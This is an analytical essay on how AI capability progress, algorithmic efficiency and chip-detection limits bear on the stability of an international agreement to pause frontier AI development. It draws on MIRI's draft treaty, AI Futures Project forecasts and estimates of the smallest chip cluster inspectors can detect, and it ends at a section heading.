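# How AI capability progress affects the stability of an international agreement to pause AI development

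## What a pause agreement would restrict and what could break it

Under a pause agreement, states would stop developing artificial intelligence (AI) beyond an agreed limit, for a set or open-ended period. Its advocates mostly fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and want to stop short of building it until researchers know how to control it. No such agreement appears to exist as of early December 2026, but there is a full draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned of human extinction from superintelligence.

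States that signed a pause agreement would have to comply with it while the technology kept changing. Chips get faster, training methods get more efficient, and inspectors and violators can both use AI. Whether these changes make a pause easier or harder to maintain depends on exactly what the parties have agreed not to do.

### How frontier AI is made

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Each is a neural network, a set of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the system responds to an input. Engineers set the weights through training, an automated process in which computers repeatedly adjust them using huge amounts of data. Pre-training is the first long run, on general material. Post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write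 a program, and does not change the weights.

A developer needs compute, algorithms and people. Compute is the chips and the calculations done on them. Researchers count training totals in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and computing capacity in H100-equivalents, one unit being the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The sum is simple:

training total = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds

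Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips that are busy half the time, which gives an H100 about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that rate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data center with 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day.

Algorithms are the methods used to design the network, select data and train the model. Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a developer short of chips can partly compensate with better methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that probably some hundreds of people are critical to frontier work.

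Of these inputs, compute is by far the easiest for an outsider to count. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce them. The largest data centers are hard to hide because of their size and power draw. Algorithms are harder to track because they can be sent by email.

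### What the MIRI draft would forbid

The draft starts with a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries form an Executive Council, which other states might join later, and oversee a technical body that runs the inspections. The draft's core is a set of limits on training runs, with numbers it presents as best guesses.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report, no approval |
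| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with code and data; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, as further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The ban's compute threshold is low enough that many existing models exceed it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art at that time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits compute instead. The low threshold leaves a margin for better algorithms, which get more capability from the same compute. The draft also caps further training of existing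 models because anyone can already download the weights of many older ones. Governments cannot recall these models, but they may be able to stop people from substantially upgrading them.

A state could evade limits on training by hiding chips, so each party would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it into declared, monitored facilities. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to those facilities and check their use with cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared jobs. Owners would keep their chips and could continue running existing models. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so inspectors could require cabling that is fast enough to run models but too slow to train new ones.

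The research limits are the most contentious part. Parties would stop work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, AI chip design and chip fabrication. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organizations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary hardware might evade all of these checks.

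Two veto rules could weaken the agreement as technology changes. The head of the technical body can tighten a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and each member has a veto. A state that benefits from a loose threshold could therefore block a lasting change. Challenge inspections, which give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, also need the Council's consensus. Read literally, this lets either of the two powers most likely to be suspected block an inspection of itself. That is strange for an agreement built on distrust, although each power would still have its own intelligence services and could learn something from the other's refusal.

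### Stability and the ways to lose it

An agreement is stable at a given time if each party does better by complying than by cheating or leaving. The same agreement can be stable one year and unstable three years later, even if its text hasn't changed.

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. Two states each choose whether to comply or cheat, and neither can see what the other does. Each would most like to cheat while the other complies, which would give it a decisive lead. Its second choice is for both to comply, its third is for both to cheat and return to the race they had before, and its last is to comply alone. Given this ranking, each state does better by cheating whatever its rival does, because it gains the lead if the rival complies and avoids falling behind if the rival cheats. Both therefore cheat, and both end up worse off than if both had complied.

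Inspection can remove the incentive to cheat. If a government expects others to discover its project and stop it before it gains a lead, cheating no longer looks like the best outcome. The incentive would also disappear if governments ranked the outcomes differently. Scher and colleagues call it illusory, arguing that superintelligence built too early would destroy its builder along with everyone else. A state that believed this would not want to cheat on a partner that complied, and would worry only about whether the partner believed it too. That is a much easier problem, but leaders do not obviously believe this. Donald Trump, speaking in Shenzhen in November 2026, described the technology as "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

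The drafters worry most about secret breakout, in which a party runs a covert project and tries to reach a decisive lead before the others can respond. Breakout time is the time from the start of the secret advance until it reaches a decisive or dangerous level. The draft lets parties respond with sanctions, then cyber sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on data centers. All of these responses depend on finding the project early enough.

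A state can also leave openly. Under the draft, it must give twelve months' notice, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and accept that others may still use force if it goes on to build superintelligence. A great power that had decided to leave seems unlikely to give up or disable its chips and equipment. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which quit the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons and kept building them despite sanctions. Better detection does little here because the state isn't hiding its departure. The distance from the permitted level to a dangerous one matters more, so the draft allows the Council to cap yearly chip production.

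Finally, a state that never joined could do the forbidden work. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They say they don't know how much longer it would take to get from the frontier to superintelligence. Under the draft, members would deny outsiders AI chips and the machines to make them, and could use the same forceful measures against them as against a cheating member.

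### Three kinds of progress

"AI progress" can mean at least three things in this debate, and they do not push the same way.

How intrusive a pause agreement has to be depends partly on how capable AI models already are when it begins, and so on when governments sign. If the models in use by then can cause catastrophic harm or do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well as training, which is far more intrusive. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously have such abilities, and they argue against waiting partly for this reason. That judgment was over a year old by the time of the 2026 summits. However, waiting would allow time to develop tamper-resistant monitoring built into chips, which would make inspection less intrusive. The estimate Scher and colleagues rely on is that developing it would take two to five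 years.

Progress in chips and algorithms during the pause could also break the agreement. Some research will evade the ban or continue in countries outside the agreement. Each gain lets a smaller cluster do what once took a larger one, so fixed thresholds gradually become less effective. The draft provides for tests of newly trained models, partly to detect this.

The remaining kind of progress is the spread of existing AI into inspection, cyber operations and the economy, which requires no new models. Because inference stays legal, ministries, companies and armies can keep finding uses for the systems they have, and new prompting techniques can improve an old model's performance. Examples include an AI system that sifts satellite images for inspectors and one that helps a covert project break into the inspectors' network.

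Governments can choose when a pause starts, at least in principle, and they can slow research, though imperfectly. They could stop the spread of existing AI only by giving up most of the benefit that the draft agreement is meant to preserve. People who disagree about whether progress strengthens or weakens a pause may both be right, because progress can improve inspection tools and also make training cheaper.

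### Where politics stands in late 2026

Some of the pressure for a slowdown in 2026 came from the AI industry. Anthropic called in June for the option of a verified pause, and a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, while Trump backed continued development and said that the United States could not let China take the lead.

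The same split appeared at the UN General Assembly that month. Twenty-two countries declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

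The United States and China nevertheless set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI in late September and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two official texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026), differ mainly in that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

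Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no mention of this in the written statements. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing.

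Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If China succeeds, a future pause would have to cover a second supply chain, which inspectors could check only with Beijing's cooperation.

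The concrete commitments in the United States so far are domestic. Sputnik reports that on December 3 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, told the White House they would have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, and would hire outside auditors by the end of December. Neither promise limits what the companies may train. Scher and colleagues outline a staged path to their agreement, and the incident channel resembles the secure communication between officials in its second stage. In that stage the two governments also disclose data center locations to each other and give notice of major training runs. Neither government has publicly committed to do so.

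## How the capability level at the start of a pause sets the breakout time

A pause agreement would freeze AI at whatever level it had reached when the agreement took effect, and a state that later cheated would start from there. It could also use the permitted models, which can already do some of the work of AI researchers. A pause at a higher level would therefore leave a cheating state with less research to do and better tools to do it with.

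A rough formula separates the two effects:

breakout time = research still needed ÷ speed of research

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose human researchers without AI help would need ten years to build a dangerous system, and today's models double their speed. A secret project that started now would need five years. If governments instead delay the pause until developers have done six of the ten years' work, and the models of that time quadruple research speed, a secret project would need only one year. Having less work remaining would by itself cut the time to two years, and the better models halve it again. A real project would also speed up over time, because it could use each improved model to help develop the next.

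### A limit defined by breakout time

An online proposal from September 2026, written ahead of that month's summit between Trump and Xi, would base the whole agreement on breakout time. Its author wants the limit set low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. The proposal defines dangerous AI as a system capable of full recursive self-improvement (developing its own successors without human help) or of enabling biological attacks on people. The author argues against freezing AI at the current frontier, banning only capabilities that are dangerous in themselves, or setting fixed caps on chips and training runs. Even a harmless model can leave a cheat too close to building a harmful one. The author borrows the idea from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb.

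A breakout time of two to three years includes a wide margin for error. The author wants at least one year in practice, because governments and international bodies react slowly, and worries that an estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. An agreement designed for three years might then allow only one, and an agreement designed for one year might allow only four months.

Governments could reach the target breakout time by lowering the permitted capability, the permitted number of chips, or both. One guess is that a pause that permitted OpenAI's GPT-6 might have about the same breakout time as one that permitted only Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.0 but twice as many chips. The limits would also change over time. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the overseers could order the destruction of the best permitted models. If someone made a model above the capability limit available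 for anyone to download, they could reduce the number of chips each party may hold.

The author believes that full recursive self-improvement was only one to two years away in September 2026, so frontier models were already too capable for a two-year rule. The author suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. This would probably lengthen the breakout time less than it seems. The author estimates that models anyone can download were six to eight months behind the best closed ones, so a violator could restart from those. It would also be hard to prove that a government had kept no copy, since the weights of even a very large model fit on a few hard drives.

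A bigger problem is that nobody can measure breakout time directly, so the parties would have to agree on a forecast, and forecasts differ a lot. *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments don't intervene. If that is right, the models of 2026 might satisfy a two-year rule even without chip limits, but they fail it if the proposal's author is right. A government that wanted to keep its newest models could choose the forecast that allowed it to, and under the MIRI draft it could also veto any lasting change to the limits.

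Still, the proposal is right to focus on how much time governments would have to catch a cheater, rather than on whether today's models are dangerous. A freeze at the current frontier could be safe on the day governments sign it but leave them almost no time to catch cheating afterwards.

### How much AI speeds up AI research today

The starting level matters more if AI is already accelerating research. Much of the evidence on whether it is comes from AI companies, because only they can observe their own research closely.

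Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind this figure. The company found no sustained twofold acceleration.

These two findings are compatible because Claude can do a large share of the tasks while speeding up research only modestly. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74 percent of the original time, so it would run about 1.35 times as fast. At a share of 90 percent, the same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up, so the gain could grow quickly as the share rises. The calculation is a simplification, since real research doesn't divide up so neatly and Claude presumably also helps with work that it doesn't lead.

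METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, instead measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The tasks mostly involve software. METR's estimate was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released in August 2025), and in spring 2026 it was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, revised their estimates of the current doubling time to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because new models had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024.

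METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so the measure became hard to interpret just as models became most relevant to a pause. Even a reliable time horizon would not measure the speed of research. If a model completes a two-day task only half the time, someone has to check which attempts succeeded. Training compute also grew exponentially over the same years, so we can't use the trend in time horizons to predict how fast a secret project with few chips would improve its models.

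Forecasts of short breakout times assume much larger speed-ups than anyone has reported so far. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives figures for the version of the scenario in which the United States keeps racing. An "automated coder" arrives in early 2030 and makes AI software research five times as fast as in 2026. A superhuman AI researcher raises this to 25 times by the middle of the year. AI that outperforms top human experts raises it to 250 times late in the year, and superintelligence raises it to 10,000 times in early 2031. Kokotajlo himself expects somewhat faster progress. He told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that AI had about a 50 percent chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028.

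If these forecasts are roughly right, there is a strong case for pausing AI development before an automated coder exists. A party that cheated would then start with models that speed up its research somewhat, and would have to build the more powerful research tools itself.

Another option is to let people use the best models, but not for AI research. Hamamoto reports that in August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested a rule of this kind, letting American companies automate research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. This could slow the companies that regulators can see, but a covert project with a copy of the newest model would ignore it.

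### Why a covert project might need a decade

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed estimates of how long a covert project would take. The group recommends a plan and forecasts what would happen if governments followed it. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, locate the world's AI chips and pause training. They later resume under joint rules, let AI advance to the level of top human experts by 2035, and stop there for several years before superintelligence arrives in 2040.

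Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who helped write Plan A but is not one of its listed authors, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the parties to this deal would find about 98.5 percent of existing chips. He says a state that secretly used the other 1.5 percent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach a decisive advantage and an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress once AI does the research on its own successors.

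Yet on the scenario's unrestricted path, AI goes from the level of top experts to superintelligence in only about two months. The two estimates are compatible because the projects have different numbers of chips and start with different models.

Much work remains at the start of the two months. At 250 times the research speed of 2026, two months is equivalent to more than forty years of research at the 2026 pace, and the speed keeps rising during those months. A company can finish this work quickly because it has top-expert AI and enormous data centers. A covert project lacks the data centers. In the scenario's branch about a Chinese covert project, the project has around 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development.

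How much this is expected to slow the project depends mainly on one estimate. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after the scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute makes the intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80 percent confidence range of 3.5 to 8. The estimate is below tenfold because progress would partly recover. At first, a company that loses nine-tenths of its compute progresses a tenth as fast, but it keeps its existing models and its researchers keep finding better methods, so each unit of remaining compute gradually achieves more. The slowdown would stay close to tenfold if better methods were extremely hard to find, and would shrink to the drop in research output alone if they were easy to find.

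The table below applies this factor to the unrestricted path, assuming that a second tenfold cut slows progress as much as the first. This simple arithmetic is much cruder than the project's own model.

| Starting point | Full compute | One-tenth | One-hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | About 1 year | 6 years (3.5 to 8) | 36 years (12 to 64) |
| AI at top-expert level | About 2 months | 1 year (7 to 16 months) | 6 years (2 to 11) |

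If a company used a quarter of the world's chips for research, half a million H100-equivalents would be one-hundredth of its research compute, so the last column is probably closest to the covert project. The rows show the effect of the starting model. With the same hidden cluster, a project that began with top-expert AI would finish in one-sixth of the time needed by one that began with an automated coder.

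The covert project in the scenario starts in 2029 with weaker models than either row assumes, but it can copy new methods because the deal makes almost all AI research public. This probably explains part of the gap between "north of a decade" and the 36 years in the table. It also explains why the scenario has the legal companies advance mainly by adding compute, since a covert project can quickly copy published methods but not data centers.

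The table also suggests that deleting the newest models lengthens breakout time less than cutting chips does. Deleting them might set a cheater back six to eight months at normal speed. If a leading company is one to two years from dangerous AI, even a fivefold slowdown from lost compute would make that five to ten years.

### How far to trust the decade

The estimate of hidden chips assumes good policing. In the project's covert-projects supplement, quoted by a commenter on the project's post about further work, China begins diverting chips one year before the deal. If the United States carries out the recommended policies competently, China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent range) without giving unambiguous evidence of a violation. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Hamamoto notes that in the scenario's main text, each side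 becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. Alexander's 1.5 percent is slightly above the top of the supplement's range.

A one-year head start may be too short. American and Chinese officials were already discussing AI risks in 2026, and the scenario's deal comes in 2029. A government that expected an agreement would have several years to set chips aside, and for much of that time nobody would be counting them.

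It is also unclear whether the decade applies to the full 1.5 percent. With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, 1.5 percent is 3 million, or six times the covert cluster in the scenario. By the project's rule, six times the compute makes progress about four times as fast. If the smaller cluster needs ten years, the larger one might need two and a half. That is still enough time to respond if somebody notices, but it leaves much less margin.

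The sixfold slowdown is also uncertain. The project says this is mostly because it doesn't know how fast software is improving now. Another important input, the effect of experiment compute on research output, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The model assumes this effect stays constant over large changes in compute, which may not hold. The model may also overstate the cheat's progress, because it assumes the cheat can keep building on its existing system indefinitely. In practice, the cheat might have to train a new system from scratch, which would be especially slow on a small cluster.

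Security is another weak point. In the scenario, the parties quickly become confident that they can prevent the theft of model weights, and they resume training in January 2030. The AI Futures Project admits that the plan relies partly on the parties eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible, though not on that exact date. It also wants better limits on how much a covert project could gain from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). A successful thief would move from the top row of the table towards the bottom row.

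Finally, the estimate of "north of a decade" is for the time to a decisive strategic advantage. The September proposal also counts the ability to enable a biological attack as dangerous, and a covert project might gain that ability years earlier. Governments therefore couldn't use the estimate as the breakout time for an agreement also meant to prevent such attacks.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges these doubts, saying that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario and that they remain substantially uncertain. The estimate still shows that a large compute disadvantage could plausibly lengthen the breakout time from months to years. I would not base an inspection schedule on the exact number, but the direction of the effect seems much more certain, because in every version of the calculation a cheat that starts with better models breaks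 out sooner.

### The objection from scarce experiments

Better automated AI researchers might not help a covert project much. Thousands of copies of a model can propose training methods, but finding out whether each method works takes chips. A covert project would have to divide its chips between running its AI researchers, testing their ideas and training the final system. Once it had more ideas than it could test, extra researchers would add little. In that case, a pause at a higher capability level would shorten breakout time mainly because the project would have less progress left to make.

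The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. In its model, experiments are the main bottleneck during the intelligence explosion, and the amount of AI labor matters less as automation proceeds, which is why the covert project in the model is so slow. Kokotajlo's advice to the Senate rests on the same view. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo cited estimates that the leading companies spend about half their compute on AI research and development, and argued that cutting this to around 10 percent would significantly slow the race.

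One reply is that a good researcher needs fewer experiments. If top-expert AI could predict which ideas would fail, a small cluster would yield more progress than it does for human researchers. Another is that many useful discoveries may not need much compute. Barnett (2025) looked at 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the total compute and the hardware used to develop each one. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He considers caps as tight as eight H100s, or the total compute used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The covert project in the scenario would have more than 60,000 times as many chips as the eight-H100 cap allows.

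Barnett's evidence is inconclusive. He found that the compute needed for innovations that took significant resources doubled every year, so future ones may be out of reach for a small cluster. Counting innovations also doesn't measure how much each contributed, and a few expensive ones could account for most of the gain. The AI Futures Project lists how limiting large experiments would affect software progress as an open question, and says that if such limits don't work, governments may have to restrict compute overall.

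The objection is strongest for a small hidden cluster. It is weaker for a state that leaves the agreement openly and keeps its data centers, because that state would have both the models and the compute for experiments. Starting from top-expert AI, it might need only the two months that the unrestricted path takes. The researcher Tom Davidson has criticized the AI Futures plan for this reason, calling the extra data centers "dry tinder" that companies could quickly redirect to forbidden research if the rules broke down. The project has responded by suggesting a version of its plan that holds AI back mainly by limiting compute, which it thinks would also be easier to enforce.

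## How cheaper training erodes the limits

A shortage of chips slows a covert project only while training requires many of them. Researchers keep finding training methods that need less compute, so a cluster too small to matter when governments signed a pause agreement could be large enough to matter a few years later.

Call the yearly rate f, meaning that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of f every year. After t years:

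compute needed = compute needed today ÷ fᵗ

At f = 3, a system that takes 90,000 chips to train today would take 30,000 next year and 10,000 the year after.

As training a model of a given capability takes less compute, a fixed limit weakens in two ways. First, developers who obey the limit can build more capable models each year. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year (f = 3), a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the limit after about a year. Second, a state that ignores the limit needs fewer chips to build something dangerous. Inspectors who first looked for giant data centers would have to look for medium-sized ones, and later for a few racks in an ordinary office building.

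Companies can also raise capability without a larger pre-training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes their shift to inference-time "reasoning", in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, and warns that this shift undermines rules based on the scale of pre-training. The MIRI draft addresses part of this problem by separately capping further training of existing models, but it leaves inference legal.

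MIRI assumes that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year, and argues that a compute limit alone would not be enough. After four years at that rate, a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would produce a model that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. The draft agreement therefore restricts research as well as training. MIRI also worries about sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues call the rate of progress "volatile and uncertain" and warn that some possible developments would make robust monitoring impossible. An average of threefold a year could consist of several slow years and then one discovery that cuts the compute requirement twentyfold. Inspectors could prepare for a steady decline, but a jump would give them no time to adjust, especially if the discoverer kept it secret.

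### Estimates of the yearly rate

Estimates of f range from about 3 to 60, largely because they measure different things.

The threefold estimate tracks the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy. Prediction accuracy is easy to compare across many years of models, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do in practice. Another estimate, of about sixfold with a wide range, is based on scores on many benchmarks, so it probably includes more of the gains from post-training and better data.

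The highest estimates, of 16 to 60, measure how much less compute a later developer needs to match a capability that somebody else has already reached. Later developers have big advantages because they know the target is reachable, can copy published methods, and can train on the outputs of stronger models.

At f = 3 the requirement halves about every seven and a half months. At f = 60 it halves every two months.

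The lower estimates are probably the better guide if a cheat wants to surpass every model that existed when the pause began, because it has nobody to copy. The catch-up rate is more relevant if the cheat wants to rebuild a model that governments have banned or destroyed. The Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. At f = 16, a team could do the same a year later with about 6,000 chips. Deleting the newest models would then give only brief protection, even if nobody kept a copy.

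### The smallest cluster inspectors can find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to work out when falling training requirements would defeat inspectors. It divides enforcement into three problems: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips go into monitored facilities, and finding existing chips outside them.

Checks on monitored chips will probably hold up fairly well as training gets cheaper, because each chip sits in a known building and inspectors can cut the power if all other checks fail. Tracking new chips should also remain possible, because so few factories make them. Both tasks get more expensive when smaller clusters become dangerous, but there is no obvious cluster size below which either stops working.

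Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection floor, the size below which inspectors can't expect to find a chip cluster, at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner isn't trying to hide it. The estimate is based mainly on how visible the cooling equipment is. A cluster of that size draws about 10 megawatts and fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers next to a small building stands out in satellite images.

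Air-cooled chillers are enough for a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, and they look like the ones on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Small clusters are also hard to pick out in electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power as a 100-chip cluster.

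The 10-megawatt figure comes from a small test. A program by the researcher Joshua Clymer identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four that were smaller. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the test doesn't show whether the smallest data center the program can detect has closer to 3,000 chips or 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centers.

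Deliberate hiding moves the floor in the opposite direction. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A government might disguise a facility as a cryptocurrency mine, which draws power at a similarly steady rate. Chip sales set a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

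Two further changes could let a project hide more computing during a pause. The first is more efficient chips. The detection floor is a limit on power and cooling, so if new chips did twice as much work per watt, a 10-megawatt site would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. The second is training one model across many sites. The floor applies to each site separately, so a project split across twenty sites could keep each one below the floor while its total computing was far above it. Using more sites would also increase the risk of discovery. If each had a 90 percent chance of staying hidden, independently of the rest, the chance that all twenty stayed hidden would be only about 12 percent.

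A floor of 10,000 chips is much too high to enforce the strictest proposals. A hidden cluster of that size would pass MIRI's limit in little more than a day. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit of 10²⁵, which the cluster would pass in less than twelve days. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, which the cluster would take just over three years to reach. MIRI's limit works only if governments can account for nearly every chip, including those satellites can't find.

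### How long the margin lasts

*Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten's summary of their paper, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The number of years that gives governments depends on where they start and on f.

Suppose that a dangerous run needs 200,000 H100-equivalents today. That is about the size of Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra if each of its chips is worth two H100s. The requirement then has to fall twentyfold to reach the floor:

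years until the floor = ln(chips needed today ÷ detection floor) ÷ ln(f)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At f = 3, the answer is ln(20) ÷ ln(3), or 2.7 years. The table shows the results of the same calculation for other rates and floors. Its last row uses the MIRI draft's cap on unmonitored clusters, as if inspectors could enforce it perfectly.

| Detection floor (H100-equivalents) | f = 3 | f = 6 | f = 16 | Highest f that lasts ten years |
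|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months | 1.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 years | 3.0 years | 1.9 years | 1.70 |
| 16 | 8.6 years | 5.3 years | 3.4 years | 2.57 |

At past rates, none of these combinations lasts ten years, including the one with perfect enforcement of a 16-chip cap. With a floor of 10,000 chips, f would have to drop to about 1.35 for the limits to last that long. If someone successfully hid 100,000 chips, the other parties would have less than a year.

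The starting figure is invented, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, at 2 million H100-equivalents, the margin at f = 3 would grow by only 2.1 years.

The example also assumes that every run takes the same time. A cheat could instead use a quarter of the chips for four times as long, and at f = 3 it could get below the floor about 15 months sooner. But it would have to keep the cluster hidden for longer, and a run lasting a year and a half or more leaves little time for failed attempts.

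### Would progress continue at this rate during a pause?

Training efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, although it's hard to say how much more slowly. Past rates of improvement come from a period when companies used enormous and growing amounts of compute for experiments and competed to release better models. A pause would take away much of that compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for the United States alone, could require companies to use all their compute for inference for a time, leaving none for experiments.

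In its work on covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimated that a tenfold cut in research compute would make progress six times slower. Applied here as a rough guide, that estimate multiplies every figure in the table by six. With a floor of 10,000, the margin would be about 16 years at an original rate of 3, ten years at 6, and six and a half at 16. At the pessimistic end of the project's range, where progress slows by a factor of only 3.5, the margins would be 9.5, 5.9 and 3.8 years. These results make a ten-year pause look possible, but they apply the estimate well outside its intended setting, an intelligence explosion in which AI does most of the research, to a world of restricted human researchers.

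Barnett's finding that many useful innovations took little compute also suggests a smaller slowdown, as do companies' incentives. If a pause stopped only the largest training runs, companies could still sell better models by making smaller runs more efficient, and firms behind the leaders would have a chance to catch up while the leaders' largest runs were on hold. A cap on compute with no limit on research could therefore push more researchers into the efficiency work that erodes the cap.

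The permitted models would also help them. If the models doubled the speed of research, the margins would halve, so the ten years in the middle case would become five. The speedup would be smaller if experiments were the bottleneck.

To bring f from 3 down to 1.35, the parties would have to slow research to about a quarter of its past speed. If f started at 6, they would have to slow research to a sixth of that speed, and if it started at 16, to about a ninth. A pause that combined a deep cut in experimental compute with real limits on research might achieve the first two slowdowns, but a ban on large training runs alone probably wouldn't.

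### Lowering the limit each year

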